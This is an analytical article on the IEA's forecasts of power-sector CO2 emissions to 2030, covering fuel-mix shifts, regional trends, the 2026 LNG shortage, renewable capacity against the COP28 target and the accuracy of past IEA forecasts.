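If carbon intensity stayed at its 2025 level, which the IEA rounds to 435 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, growth in generation would add about 2,550 million tonnes to annual emissions by 2030. The cleaner mix of plants removes about 2,790 million tonnes, which leaves the forecast fall of 242 million tonnes. That fall is small compared with the other two figures, so a modest error in either could turn it into a rise. Carbon intensity fell by 2.6% in 2024 and 3% in 2025. If it kept falling by 3% a year while generation grew as forecast, emissions would be 1.6% higher in 2030 than in 2025.

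Carbon intensity falls whenever generation grows faster than emissions, so it can fall even when emissions do not. Most of the forecast 17% fall by 2030 comes from growth in generation. If the world's fossil-fuelled plants emitted as much in 2030 as in 2025, intensity would still drop by 15.5%, because the same CO2 would be spread over more electricity.

For the same reason, some countries' emissions rise even as their electricity gets cleaner. The figures below are the IEA's, except for the change in Southeast Asia's emissions, which is an estimate based on forecast demand growth.

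| | Carbon intensity, 2025 | Carbon intensity, 2030 | Intensity, change per year | Emissions, change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 170 g/kWh | 90 g/kWh | About −13% | −11% |
| China | 530 g/kWh | 415 g/kWh | −4.8% | −0.2% |
| India | 695 g/kWh | 585 g/kWh | −3.4% | +2.4% |
| United States | – | – | −3.2% | −1.4% |
| Southeast Asia | 640 g/kWh | 615 g/kWh | −0.7% | About +4.6% |

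The carbon intensity of India's electricity falls slightly faster than that of US electricity, but India's generation grows about three times as fast, so its emissions rise while US emissions fall. By 2030, Southeast Asia replaces India as the region with the most carbon-intensive electricity among those the IEA compares.

These intensities are per kilowatt-hour generated. Some electricity never reaches consumers, so the world average per kilowatt-hour consumed was higher in 2025, at about 490 grams.

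### Less coal and oil, more gas

Emissions fall because the fuel mix shifts from coal and oil towards gas, even though plants other than renewable and nuclear ones generate 119 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. If the mix stayed the same, that extra generation would raise emissions by about 90 million tonnes.

The IEA's summary tables do not divide emissions by fuel, but illustrative emission factors give a good estimate of the split. The table assumes 950 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for coal, 700 for oil and other non-renewable fuels, and 450 for gas. Multiplying these factors by output reproduces the IEA's world totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025 to within 10 million tonnes each year, though slightly different factors would fit almost as well.

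| Source | Assumed emissions | Change in output, 2025–2030 | Estimated change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 950 g/kWh | −476 TWh | −452 million tonnes |
| Oil and other non-renewables | 700 g/kWh | −331 TWh | −232 million tonnes |
| Gas | 450 g/kWh | +926 TWh | +417 million tonnes |
| Renewables and nuclear | 0 | +5,754 TWh | 0 |
| Total | | +5,874 TWh | −267 million tonnes |

The estimated total is close to the IEA's fall of 242 million tonnes. Changes in coal and gas emissions nearly offset each other, leaving a net fall of 35 million tonnes. Most of the remaining decline matches the drop in oil, even though oil supplies less than 3% of the world's electricity. More than half of the drop in oil-fired output is in the Middle East, where gas replaces much of it. Each kilowatt-hour switched from oil to gas saves only about 250 grams of emissions, compared with 500 for coal to gas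 and 950 for coal to solar or wind.

Faster growth in low-emissions supply could have little effect on emissions if demand also grew faster. With demand as forecast, it would cut emissions quickly. If renewables and nuclear grew by a quarter more than forecast, they would supply about 1,440 TWh more in 2030, and if all of that replaced coal, emissions would be about 10% lower than forecast.

### Adding up the regions

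| Region | Emissions, 2025 (million tonnes) | Emissions, 2030 (million tonnes) | Change in emissions (million tonnes) | Change in coal-fired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific | 9,213 | 9,362 | +149 | +14 TWh |
| Americas | 1,979 | 1,825 | −154 | −265 TWh |
| Middle East | 854 | 856 | +2 | −1 TWh |
| Europe | 758 | 470 | −288 | −220 TWh |
| Eurasia | 599 | 632 | +33 | −5 TWh |
| Africa | 482 | 499 | +17 | +2 TWh |
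| World | 13,886 | 13,644 | −242 | −476 TWh |

Europe's emissions fall by 288 million tonnes, which is more than the fall in the world total, because emissions in the rest of the world rise by 46 million tonnes, or 0.4%. Europe produced only 5.5% of power-sector emissions in 2025. The European Union accounts for roughly 210 million tonnes of Europe's reduction, judging by its carbon intensity and the forecast rate of decline.

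The decline in coal-fired generation is even more concentrated by region. Between 2025 and 2030, it falls by 485 TWh in Europe and the Americas combined, slightly more than the net global decline, and barely changes elsewhere. Asia Pacific, which burns most of the world's coal, generates 14 TWh more from it over the same period.

Asia's emissions therefore rise mainly because of gas. At the emission factors above, its extra 344 TWh of gas-fired output adds about 155 million tonnes, while burning less oil cuts about 30 million. The LNG shortage could raise or lower Asia's emissions, depending on what replaces the gas. If coal plants supplied half of the additional gas-fired output instead, emissions would be 86 million tonnes higher than forecast, whereas if solar and wind supplied that half, they would be 77 million tonnes lower.

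Asia's total also combines large rises and falls. China's power plants emit about 5,700 million tonnes a year, two-fifths of the world total, so even a fall of 0.2% a year lowers that by nearly 60 million tonnes by 2030. India adds about 175 million tonnes and Southeast Asia more than 200 million. The region as a whole rises by only 149 million tonnes, so the other countries must together cut around 200 million, probably mostly in Japan, Korea and Australia. Part of that cut depends on Japan's reactor restarts. The extra 90 TWh of nuclear output in the forecast would avoid 40 million tonnes if it replaced gas and 85 million if it replaced coal.

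In 2025, emissions fell by 98 million tonnes in Asia Pacific and rose by 59 million in the Americas. Both changes reverse in the forecast. Of the three regions with the largest changes, only Europe is forecast to continue in the same direction, with emissions falling by an average of 58 million tonnes a year, compared with 12 million in 2025.

### If coal in the Americas does not decline

The IEA forecasts that coal-fired output in the Americas will fall by 265 TWh from its 2025 level of 915 TWh. Most of the decline is in the United States, where federal policy favours keeping coal plants open, so it may be smaller than forecast. If the region's output stayed at its 2025 level, the effect on emissions would depend on which other plants generated less as a result.

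If the extra coal power replaced new wind and solar power, it would add about 250 million tonnes of emissions, and the world's emissions would be 0.1% higher in 2030 than in 2025. If it replaced gas, it would add about 130 million tonnes and cancel a little over half of the forecast decline. The increase would probably be slightly larger than that, because the IEA's totals imply that gas plants in the Americas emit around 410 grams per kilowatt-hour, less than the world average.

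Coal plants that stay open are more likely to displace gas than renewables, because solar parks and wind farms cost almost nothing to run. But if owners kept enough coal plants open to deter developers from building new solar parks, coal would displace some renewable output too.

Coal-fired output looks unlikely to stop declining altogether on current evidence. The IEA expects US coal demand to fall by 7% in 2026, in line with its February forecast for coal-fired output, while the EIA's October outlook implies that US coal-fired output will fall by about 3.5% a year to 2027. If coal-fired output in the Americas fell at that slower rate until 2030, it would be 116 TWh higher than forecast that year. The world's emissions would still fall, but by about 130 to 185 million tonnes instead of 242 million.

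A much smaller error in the forecast for Asia would have the same effect. An extra 255 TWh of coal-fired output there, whether it replaced clean power or met additional demand, would erase the world decline. That is 2.9% of Asia Pacific's forecast coal-fired output in 2030, and it would take growth of only 0.6% a year, instead of none, to produce it. One extra percentage point of annual demand growth in China could add more than twice as much. Whether world emissions rise or fall therefore depends more on a few percent of Asia's coal-fired output than on how many American coal plants close.

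### The July revision

In July 2026 the IEA forecast that emissions from electricity generation would rise by 1% that year and stay flat in 2027. A year earlier it had expected a slight fall in 2026. It attributes the rise to the switch from gas to coal and to weather that increased coal-fired and oil-fired output in the first half of the year. The forecast increase in coal-fired output, about 150 TWh, is enough on its own to account for the rise. At 950 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would add about 140 million tonnes of emissions, or 1% of the total.

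Changes in coal-fired output since July have roughly offset each other in the two largest coal-burning countries. Output rose by a little over 70 TWh in India from July to November and fell by perhaps 80 TWh in China from July to October. The 1% forecast still looks reasonable, although the IEA had already allowed for strong demand and a weak monsoon in India, and the LNG shortage has lasted longer than it assumed.

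If emissions rise by 1% in 2026 and level off in 2027, they will be about 14,025 million tonnes in both years. To reach the February figure for 2030, they would then have to fall by about 380 million tonnes in three years, or 0.9% a year. By comparison, emissions rose by 1.5% in 2023 and 1.4% in 2024, and fell by 0.2% in 2025.

The levelling-off in 2027 is not assured either. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) attributes it to renewables and a strong increase in nuclear power, and the fuller July forecast also relies on gas. If emissions rose by another 1% in 2027 because LNG stayed scarce, the required fall would be about 1.2% a year. If they then stayed flat, they would be only about 2% above their 2025 level in 2030. "Plateau" would still be a fair description, but the peak would be later and slightly higher.

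These calculations apply July's growth rates to February's base, which the IEA may since have revised. Its July update includes about 400 TWh of additional demand in 2025. At the world's average carbon intensity, generating that much electricity would emit about 175 million tonnes of CO2, nearly three-quarters of the forecast five-year decline. Smaller revisions are routine. In July 2025 the IEA estimated that emissions grew by 1.2% in 2024, and it later raised the figure to 1.4%. The difference is about 27 million tonnes, almost the same as the estimated fall in emissions in 2025, so it is too early to be sure that emissions fell that year.

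Power-sector emissions could rise in 2026 even if total emissions have peaked. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, finds that global CO2 emissions might have peaked in 2025, as Evans reports in *IEA* (2026). Electricity accounts for about 40% of the total, so a 1% rise in power-sector emissions raises the total by 0.4%. Other emissions would have to fall by about 0.7% to offset that. Scarce oil and gas make such a fall plausible in 2026, but a peak that depends on a shortage could be temporary.

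### What the total leaves out

The IEA's total covers only CO2 from electricity generation, so it excludes methane leaks from gas wells, pipelines and LNG plants. Over a century, a tonne of methane causes about 30 times as much warming as a tonne of CO2. If 1% of the gas leaked before reaching a power plant, the leak would add the equivalent of about 50 grams of CO2 per kWh to the 450 grams from burning the rest. For the extra 926 TWh of gas-fired output, that is equivalent to about 46 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or about 140 million at a leakage rate of 3%.

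Coal mines also release methane, so lower coal use offsets some of the methane that leaks from gas supply. Omitting these leaks still matters because the forecast fall in emissions depends on replacing coal and oil with gas, and leaks reduce the benefit. They matter more over shorter periods, since a tonne of methane causes more than 80 times as much warming as a tonne of CO2 over 20 years.

Producing and transporting fuel also emits CO2. LNG plants, for example, burn some of the gas they receive to power their compressors. Building power plants causes emissions too, because it takes steel, cement and, for solar panels, a lot of electricity. National statistics record most of these emissions under industry or transport, but the IEA's total already includes emissions from the power plants that supply solar factories.

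Burning wood or other plant material also releases CO2. Energy statistics normally count these emissions as zero, on the grounds that the carbon came from the air and that any loss of forest appears in land-use accounts. Bioenergy supplies perhaps 2% of the world's electricity, and its smokestack emissions could plausibly be several hundred million tonnes a year, more than the entire forecast decline. How much these emissions warm the planet depends on what power stations burn. Crop waste would soon have rotted and released its carbon anyway, but a felled tree can take decades to grow back.

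The total also leaves out the emissions avoided when electricity replaces other fuels. Transport accounts for a little more than a tenth of forecast demand growth, or roughly 600 TWh. If all of that powered electric cars using 0.18 kWh per kilometre, and they replaced petrol cars emitting 170 grams of CO2 per kilometre, exhaust emissions would fall by about 570 million tonnes. The forecast counts the emissions from generating this electricity, but the savings appear in the figures for transport, so overall emissions can fall while those from power plants stay flat.

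### Measured against climate goals

A plateau falls far short of what the agency's net-zero pathway requires, in which the whole energy system reaches net zero in 2050. If power plants cut their emissions by the same amount every year to reach net zero by then, they would emit about 11,100 million tonnes in 2030, 20% less than in 2025. The forecast cut is less than a tenth as large. This comparison understates the gap, because power plants have to cut emissions sooner than most other sectors for electric cars, heat pumps and furnaces to deliver their full benefit.

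Power demand grows by more than 50% by 2035 in the net-zero scenario of the 2025 outlook, compared with around 40% in the other two main scenarios, according to Argus Media's *Age of electricity has arrived* (2025). Extending the February forecast's growth rate from 2030 to 2035 would also give about 40%. Net zero therefore requires both more electricity and much lower emissions from generating it. Gas Outlook reports that renewable capacity in the scenario grows fourfold by 2035, or about 14% a year.

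Governments set a nearer target in December 2023 at COP28, the United Nations climate summit in Dubai, where they agreed to work towards tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030, to about 11,000 GW. The February report forecasts electricity generation, so comparing it with the target requires an estimate of capacity. If new solar, wind and hydropower plants have typical yields, generating an extra 5,325 TWh from renewables would take around 3,700 GW of new capacity. With the roughly 5,000 GW in operation at the end of 2025, the total would be about 9,000 GW.

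The capacity shortfall could be between 1,500 and 2,500 GW, and the output per gigawatt is also uncertain. If the shortfall were 2,000 GW and each gigawatt generated 1.3 TWh a year, closing it would add 2,600 TWh of electricity in 2030. That could cut power-sector emissions by about 14% if it replaced the average mix of fossil fuels and by 18% if it replaced only coal. These cuts would require grids to absorb all the additional output, which is doubtful given how much wind and solar power operators already curtail.

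The IEA's warming estimates reflect the same gap. Its 2025 outlook described the world as heading for 2.5–3 °C of warming. The 2026 edition puts warming this century at 2.4 °C or more, according to Evans, and its net-zero pathway peaks at 1.7 °C and stays above 1.5 °C for decades before returning to that level by 2100. These estimates cover the whole energy system, so the electricity forecast alone cannot confirm or refute them.

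Flat emissions would still be an improvement on the past decade, when emissions rose by 13%, or about 1,600 million tonnes, even as carbon intensity fell by 14%, according to the IEA. Demand grew by 2.8% a year then and is now forecast to grow by 3.6% a year. If intensity kept falling at its average rate for the decade, about 1.5% a year, emissions would reach roughly 15,200 million tonnes in 2030, which is 1,600 million tonnes above the forecast.

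The change also seems likely to last, because it comes mainly from solar panels and wind turbines that will run for decades. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) compares scenarios from several organisations, and in most of them wind and solar supply more than half of the world's electricity by 2050. The IEA forecasts that their share will rise by two percentage points a year to 27% in 2030, and at that pace it would pass half in about 2042. Resources for the Future cautions that keeping up recent growth will probably require continued policy support.

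Even if emissions stay flat, power plants would emit nearly 70 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2026 to 2030, and warming depends on how much CO2 accumulates in the air. If demand grew more slowly than forecast, at the past decade's rate of 2.8% a year, and renewables and nuclear still grew as forecast, emissions would be 9–11% lower in 2030 than in 2025.

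## The forecast beside the IEA's earlier and later ones

The IEA usually forecasts a year several times before that year ends. It forecast 2025 in January and July 2024 and again in February and July 2025, which gives a short but useful track record. Nuclear output reached its record when the IEA had forecast it would, and solar grew about as fast as forecast. Coal-fired output and emissions were mostly higher than forecast.

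### The same milestones in six editions

The table's January 2024 figures come from the IEA's *Electricity 2024* (2024) and its launch statement, *Clean sources of generation are set to cover all of the world’s* (2024). The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update* (2024) revised them that July. The February 2025 figures come from the IEA's *Electricity 2025* (2025) and its summary, *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*. The July 2025 figures come from the IEA's *Global electricity demand on course to expand robustly in 2025 and 2026* (2025).

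| Edition | Renewables pass coal | Nuclear record | Coal-fired output | Power-sector emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | By early 2025 | By 2025 | −1.7% a year to 2026 | −2.4% in 2024, then smaller falls |
| July 2024 | By 2025 | 2025 | Up less than 1% in 2024, modest fall in 2025 | Slight rise in 2024, fall of less than 1% in 2025 |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 2025 and every year after | Flat to 2027 | Flat to 2027 |
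| July 2025 | 2025 or 2026 | 2025 | −0.5% in 2025, −1.3% in 2026 | Flat in 2025, fall of less than 1% in 2026 |
| February 2026 | Under way | Reached in 2025 | −0.9% a year to 2030 | Flat to 2030 |
| July 2026 | 2026 | Slower growth in 2026, over 4% in 2027 | +1.4% in 2026, decline in 2027 | +1% in 2026, flat in 2027 |
| Outcome | Near parity in 2025 | 2025 | +1.4% in 2024, −0.3% in 2025 | +1.4% in 2024, −0.2% in 2025 |

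In February 2026 the IEA described renewables' overtaking of coal as "in line with previous IEA forecasts". That fits the July 2025 edition, which forecast it for 2025 or 2026. The three editions before that all forecast it for 2025, which was a year too early by the IEA's own data but correct by Ember's.

The date slipped mainly because coal did not decline. If coal-fired output had fallen by 1.7% a year from 2023, it would have been about 10,280 TWh in 2025, and renewables would have exceeded it by more than 450 TWh. Renewables also fell short of the IEA's July 2024 forecast that they would supply 35% of the world's electricity in 2025, which would have been about 11,200 TWh rather than the 10,734 TWh they supplied.

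The IEA's forecasts gave the right year for record nuclear output but the wrong annual growth rates. In July 2024 the agency expected output to grow by 1.6% in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025, but it grew by 3% and then 1.2%. Over the two years combined, the forecast was too high by only about one percentage point.

### Unexpected demand in 2024

The largest error was in the January 2024 emissions forecast. The IEA expected power-sector emissions to fall by 2.4% in 2024, which would have taken them to about 13,390 million tonnes, but they reached about 13,910 million. It had written that emissions were "entering structural decline", but replaced this with "plateauing" six months later.

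Higher demand than forecast explains roughly half of the error. The agency forecast average growth of 3.4% a year, but demand grew by 4.4% in 2024, which was about 260 TWh more than the average rate implied. If coal plants supplied all of the extra electricity, they emitted about 250 million tonnes of CO2. China accounted for around 160 TWh of the extra demand, because its consumption rose by 7% instead of the forecast 5.1%.

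Weather also caused some of the error. The IEA attributes the strong demand of 2024 to intense heatwaves as well as industrial activity, and Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2025* (2025) also reports that heatwaves amplified it. Hydropower cannot explain the error, since it recovered that year from the droughts of 2023. Fuel prices probably don't explain it either, because gas was cheap in the United States, where it competes most directly with coal.

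The other half of the error probably came from supply. The January 2024 edition forecast that fossil fuels' share of generation would fall from 61% in 2023 to 54% in 2026. By 2025 it had fallen only to 58%, so more than half of the forecast decline would have to happen in 2026.

The agency underestimated demand in 2024, then raised its forecasts for 2025 too far. In the table, "average" marks a multi-year average used in place of a figure for 2025 alone.

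| Forecast of demand growth in 2025 | January 2024 | July 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.4% (average) | 4% | 3.9% (average) | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| China | 4.9% | 6.2% | 6% (average) | 5% | 5.1% |
| India | Above 6% (average) | 6.8% | 6.3% (average) | 4% | 1.4% |
| United States | 1% (average) | 1.9% | 2% (average) | 2.3% | 2.1% |

For China, the oldest forecast was more accurate than the two that followed. The July 2026 update may also prove less accurate than the forecast before it, because it raised the forecast for Chinese demand and the autumn's data point to slower growth.

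### Weather errors that cancelled out in 2025

By July 2025 the IEA had half a year of data, and its forecast for world coal-fired output was only 0.2 percentage points too low. The underlying national forecasts, from its supply chapter, were much less accurate.

| Change in 2025 | Solar, forecast | Solar, outcome | Coal, forecast | Coal, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | +45% | +43% | −1.9% | −1.2% |
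| India | +40% | +24% | +0.5% | −3.2% |
| United States | +26% | +26% | +8% | +13% |
| European Union | +22% | +22% | −3% | −6% |

India's coal plants generated about 50 TWh less than forecast, while China's generated about 40 TWh more and those in the United States about 30 TWh more. These errors mostly cancelled out, so the forecast of the world total was accurate partly by luck.

The forecast error for India came from the weather. The monsoon had already arrived early when the IEA made the forecast, but the agency expected demand and coal to recover in the second half of the year, and they didn't. In China, wind output grew by 12% instead of the forecast 17%, a shortfall of about 50 TWh, which is slightly more than the error for coal. Low wind speeds and rising curtailment could both have contributed.

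The error in the US coal forecast is harder to explain. Gas-fired output fell by 3.6%, exactly as forecast, so a bigger switch from gas to coal can't be the reason. Higher demand can't be either, because demand grew slightly less than expected. Wind output was about 10 TWh below forecast, which explains only roughly a third of the extra coal-fired output.

The IEA assumes normal weather for the months ahead, which is sensible because nobody can forecast a windy year. It expected the European Union's renewable output to rise by 12% in 2026 and its coal-fired output to fall by more than 20%. Judging by the first half of the year, renewable output will grow by closer to 5%.

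Forecast errors caused by weather would average out over a few years if they were random. Recently, though, most of the unexpected weather has raised fossil-fuelled output: drought in 2023, heat in 2024, little wind and rain in Europe in 2025, and El Niño in 2026. India's mild 2025 is the main exception. Four years are too few to establish a bias, but there could be one if the agency bases its normal summer on cooler decades.

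### Gas prices in 2026

The July 2025 forecast for 2026 was wrong for a different reason. The IEA expected coal-fired output to fall by 1.3%, partly because it thought power companies would switch from coal to gas. The loss of LNG supplies through the Strait of Hormuz made them switch from gas to coal instead, and the agency now expects coal-fired output to rise by 1.4%. The two forecasts differ by about 290 TWh, partly because of weather and Indian demand.

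*Electricity 2026* kept the assumption of cheaper LNG without showing what would happen if it proved wrong, though it would be unfair to fault a forecaster for not predicting a war.

The successive forecasts of coal output in 2026 give a rough idea of how far to trust the forecast for 2030. If the July 2026 forecast is right, output in 2026 will be about 10,910 TWh. On that basis, the January 2024 edition, which implied about 10,100 TWh, was 8% too low. The February 2025 edition, which expected no change, was 1% too low, and the July 2025 update was 3% too low.

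All three errors are in the same direction, and two are about as large as, or larger than, the 4.4% decline in coal-fired output that the February 2026 forecast projects over five years. A 3% error in the same direction would remove about two-thirds of that decline, and an 8% error would put output in 2030 about 3% above its 2025 level.

The forecasts of a plateau in emissions have held up better. In February 2025 the IEA expected emissions to stay flat until 2027, with an average change of −0.1%. On the July 2026 figures, emissions in 2027 will be about 0.8% above their 2024 level. Carbon intensity would be about 408 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with the 400 grams forecast.

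### Does the old solar bias affect these forecasts?

The agency's best-known errors are in the solar power figures of its long-term scenarios. Auke Hoekstra, an energy researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the yearly solar additions in each *World Energy Outlook* with actual installations. Installations rose more and more steeply, but each successive outlook showed yearly additions staying almost flat from then on. Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell found in 2015 that the world had just reached the solar capacity that the 2010 outlook had shown for 2024.

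The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. For a long time, its main scenario showed where existing and announced policies would lead, and governments kept adopting new ones. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism, since a scenario that excludes future subsidies will be too low if governments introduce them. It is less convincing on costs, because solar panels became cheaper far sooner than the scenarios assumed, and that assumption was wrong even if the scenarios were not forecasts. Planners and investors also used the main scenario as a baseline.

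The agency's *Electricity* reports are forecasts, so it cannot defend them in the same way, but they have mostly been fairly accurate. In July 2024 it expected solar output to grow by 33% that year, and Ember measured 29%. In February 2025 it expected solar to add roughly 600 TWh a year, and solar added 620 TWh in the first year. Its mid-2025 forecasts for the United States and the EU were correct to the nearest percentage point, but its forecast for India was much too high.

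In July 2024, the IEA forecast that wind and solar would generate 18% of the world's electricity in 2025, but they generated 17%. The Progress Playbook's *Renewables will overtake coal as world's biggest power source next year* (2024), which reported the forecast, noted that critics often accuse the IEA of underestimating the two sources.

Solar growth is easier to forecast one or two years ahead, because many of the solar parks are already under construction. The old bias could still appear in the later years of a five-year forecast. *Electricity 2026* forecasts that solar will add about the same amount every year to 2030, and the earlier scenarios were wrong because they assumed similarly flat annual additions.

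A flat line may be more plausible now than it was in 2010, because solar is a much larger industry and curtailment and low midday prices have begun to limit it in several countries. The IEA's scenarios have also become bolder. The 2024 outlook showed solar becoming the largest source of electricity by 2033, according to Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030*. The February 2026 forecast points to about 2038. Much of that gap depends on how quickly coal declines, which the IEA has recently been too optimistic about.

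### Renewables 2026

*Renewables 2026*, the IEA's annual renewable energy forecast, appeared in early November. It puts global renewable capacity additions from 2026 to 2031 at almost 4,800 GW, with solar supplying more than three-quarters and onshore wind the next-largest share, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA forecasts almost 4,800 GW of renewable capacity additions through 2031* (2026). Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* gives a more exact total of 4,770 GW, 57% more than in the previous six years, and reports that additions will dip in 2026 before surging.

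The world total is consistent with February's electricity forecast. If developers add 800–900 GW in 2031, they will have added about 3,900 GW in the five years to 2030, slightly more than the roughly 3,700 GW that the February forecast requires. The margin is small because most of the additions are solar and grids will curtail some of the new output.

The outlook has changed most for China. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the agency has lowered its forecast for the country by 13% and that solar installations there have fallen by 55%. The comparison probably includes the rush before the June 2025 deadline for fixed prices, which would exaggerate the fall. China still accounts for 53% of the world's forecast additions to 2031, or about 420 GW a year, only slightly less than the solar and wind capacity it added in 2025.

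A cut of 13% is nonetheless large. If it applies to the whole six-year period, it removes about 380 GW, which could have generated nearly 500 TWh a year. February's forecast of flat Chinese coal output probably relied on the earlier, higher figures. Coal plants would have to fill most of the gap unless demand also grew more slowly, and there are signs that it is. Demand growth one percentage point lower each year would more than offset the lost generation.

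Other countries make up for much of the loss. For the first time, the IEA expects emerging and developing economies outside China to add as much renewable capacity as advanced economies, roughly 1,100 GW each by 2031. Solar panels in a sunny country that is short of electricity may also displace more fossil fuel than panels in a Chinese province where some solar output is already wasted.

In the IEA's main case, global renewable capacity reaches 9,710 GW in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *IEA Forecast Puts Global Renewable Capacity Short of 2030 Goal* (2026). This is about 1,290 GW short of the goal governments set at COP28 of tripling capacity by that year. In an accelerated case, capacity reaches the goal in 2031.

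That shortfall is smaller than the 1,500–2,500 GW estimated from February's generation figures. The new forecast implies that about 5,800 GW was operating at the end of 2025, well above the 5,000 GW assumed in that estimate. Much of that difference could arise because some organisations count solar capacity by the output of the panels and others by the smaller amount that reaches the grid. Closing a shortfall of 1,290 GW would cut power-sector emissions in 2030 by around 9–12%.

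The IEA's forecast of progress towards tripling renewable capacity by 2030 has barely changed in two years. Carbon Brief reports that the 2024 outlook forecast 2.7-fold growth by 2030, and the later figure of 9,710 GW would be growth of about 2.65-fold. Lower forecasts for China and the United States have roughly offset higher ones elsewhere.

### World Energy Outlook 2026

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), published on 19 November, covers the whole energy system and looks decades further ahead. Its three main scenarios differ in what they assume about governments, as Evans explains:

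- The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies that are already law or in force. In effect, governments abandon every other plan they have announced.
- The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet put into force. It leaves out pledges without firm policies behind them.
- The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 scenario works backwards from a limit of 1.5 °C of warming in 2100.

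The main scenarios changed little from the previous year despite the gas shock, so the 2025 edition is still a reasonable guide to how they differ. In that edition, coal use began to fall before 2030 under both current and stated policies, while gas use kept growing into the 2030s. Nuclear capacity rose by at least a third by 2035 in every scenario. February's forecast shows the same trends in the power sector, with coal falling slightly and gas and nuclear growing.

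The IEA's current-policies and stated-policies scenarios diverge mostly after 2030. Oil and gas use keeps growing to 2050 under current policies, while total fossil-fuel use peaks before 2030 under stated policies. Over the five years that *Electricity 2026* covers, the choice of scenario matters less than the weather or the price of gas.

Only the net-zero scenario departs sharply from February, because it needs emissions from power plants to fall steeply before 2030.

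The 2026 edition includes a new case in which countries respond more strongly to the Hormuz crisis. Oil and gas decline more steeply in this case, according to Evans. Within the electricity forecast, the growth in gas-fired output is most at risk. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, told Carbon Brief that the crisis is "turbocharging" electrification, which would raise electricity demand at the same time. Emissions could rise or fall, depending on whether coal plants or renewables supplied the electricity that gas plants did not.

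The outlook also projects that renewables will become the world's largest source of energy in the early 2040s, about 15 years after they become the largest source of electricity. The date for energy is later because vehicles, boilers and factories burn so much oil and gas.

### The dispute with the United States

The US government's objection to the scenarios is the opposite of the solar researchers'. In July 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, threatened to take the United States out of the IEA unless the agency changed how it operated, and dismissed its projection that oil demand would peak. A year earlier, Republican members of Congress had complained that the agency had stopped modelling current policies and become an advocate for the energy transition. They argued that projections of falling demand could discourage investment in oil and gas and leave the world short of both.

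The IEA answered that it presents several possible futures and does not predict any of them. In its 2025 outlook, it also brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which it had dropped in 2020. But it kept the net-zero scenario, and both scenarios are in the 2026 edition.

The restored scenario is a useful comparison but not a neutral baseline, because governments usually carry out some, but not all, of their plans. Earlier outlooks underestimated solar partly because they assumed that policies would not change.

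In its short-term forecasts, the IEA has repeatedly underestimated coal-fired output, which supports the American suspicion that it is too quick to see fossil fuels declining. But its recent solar forecasts were close, and the coal errors came largely from demand, weather and a war. The electricity forecasts also provide little evidence about oil, the main subject of the American complaint, because power plants burn so little of it.
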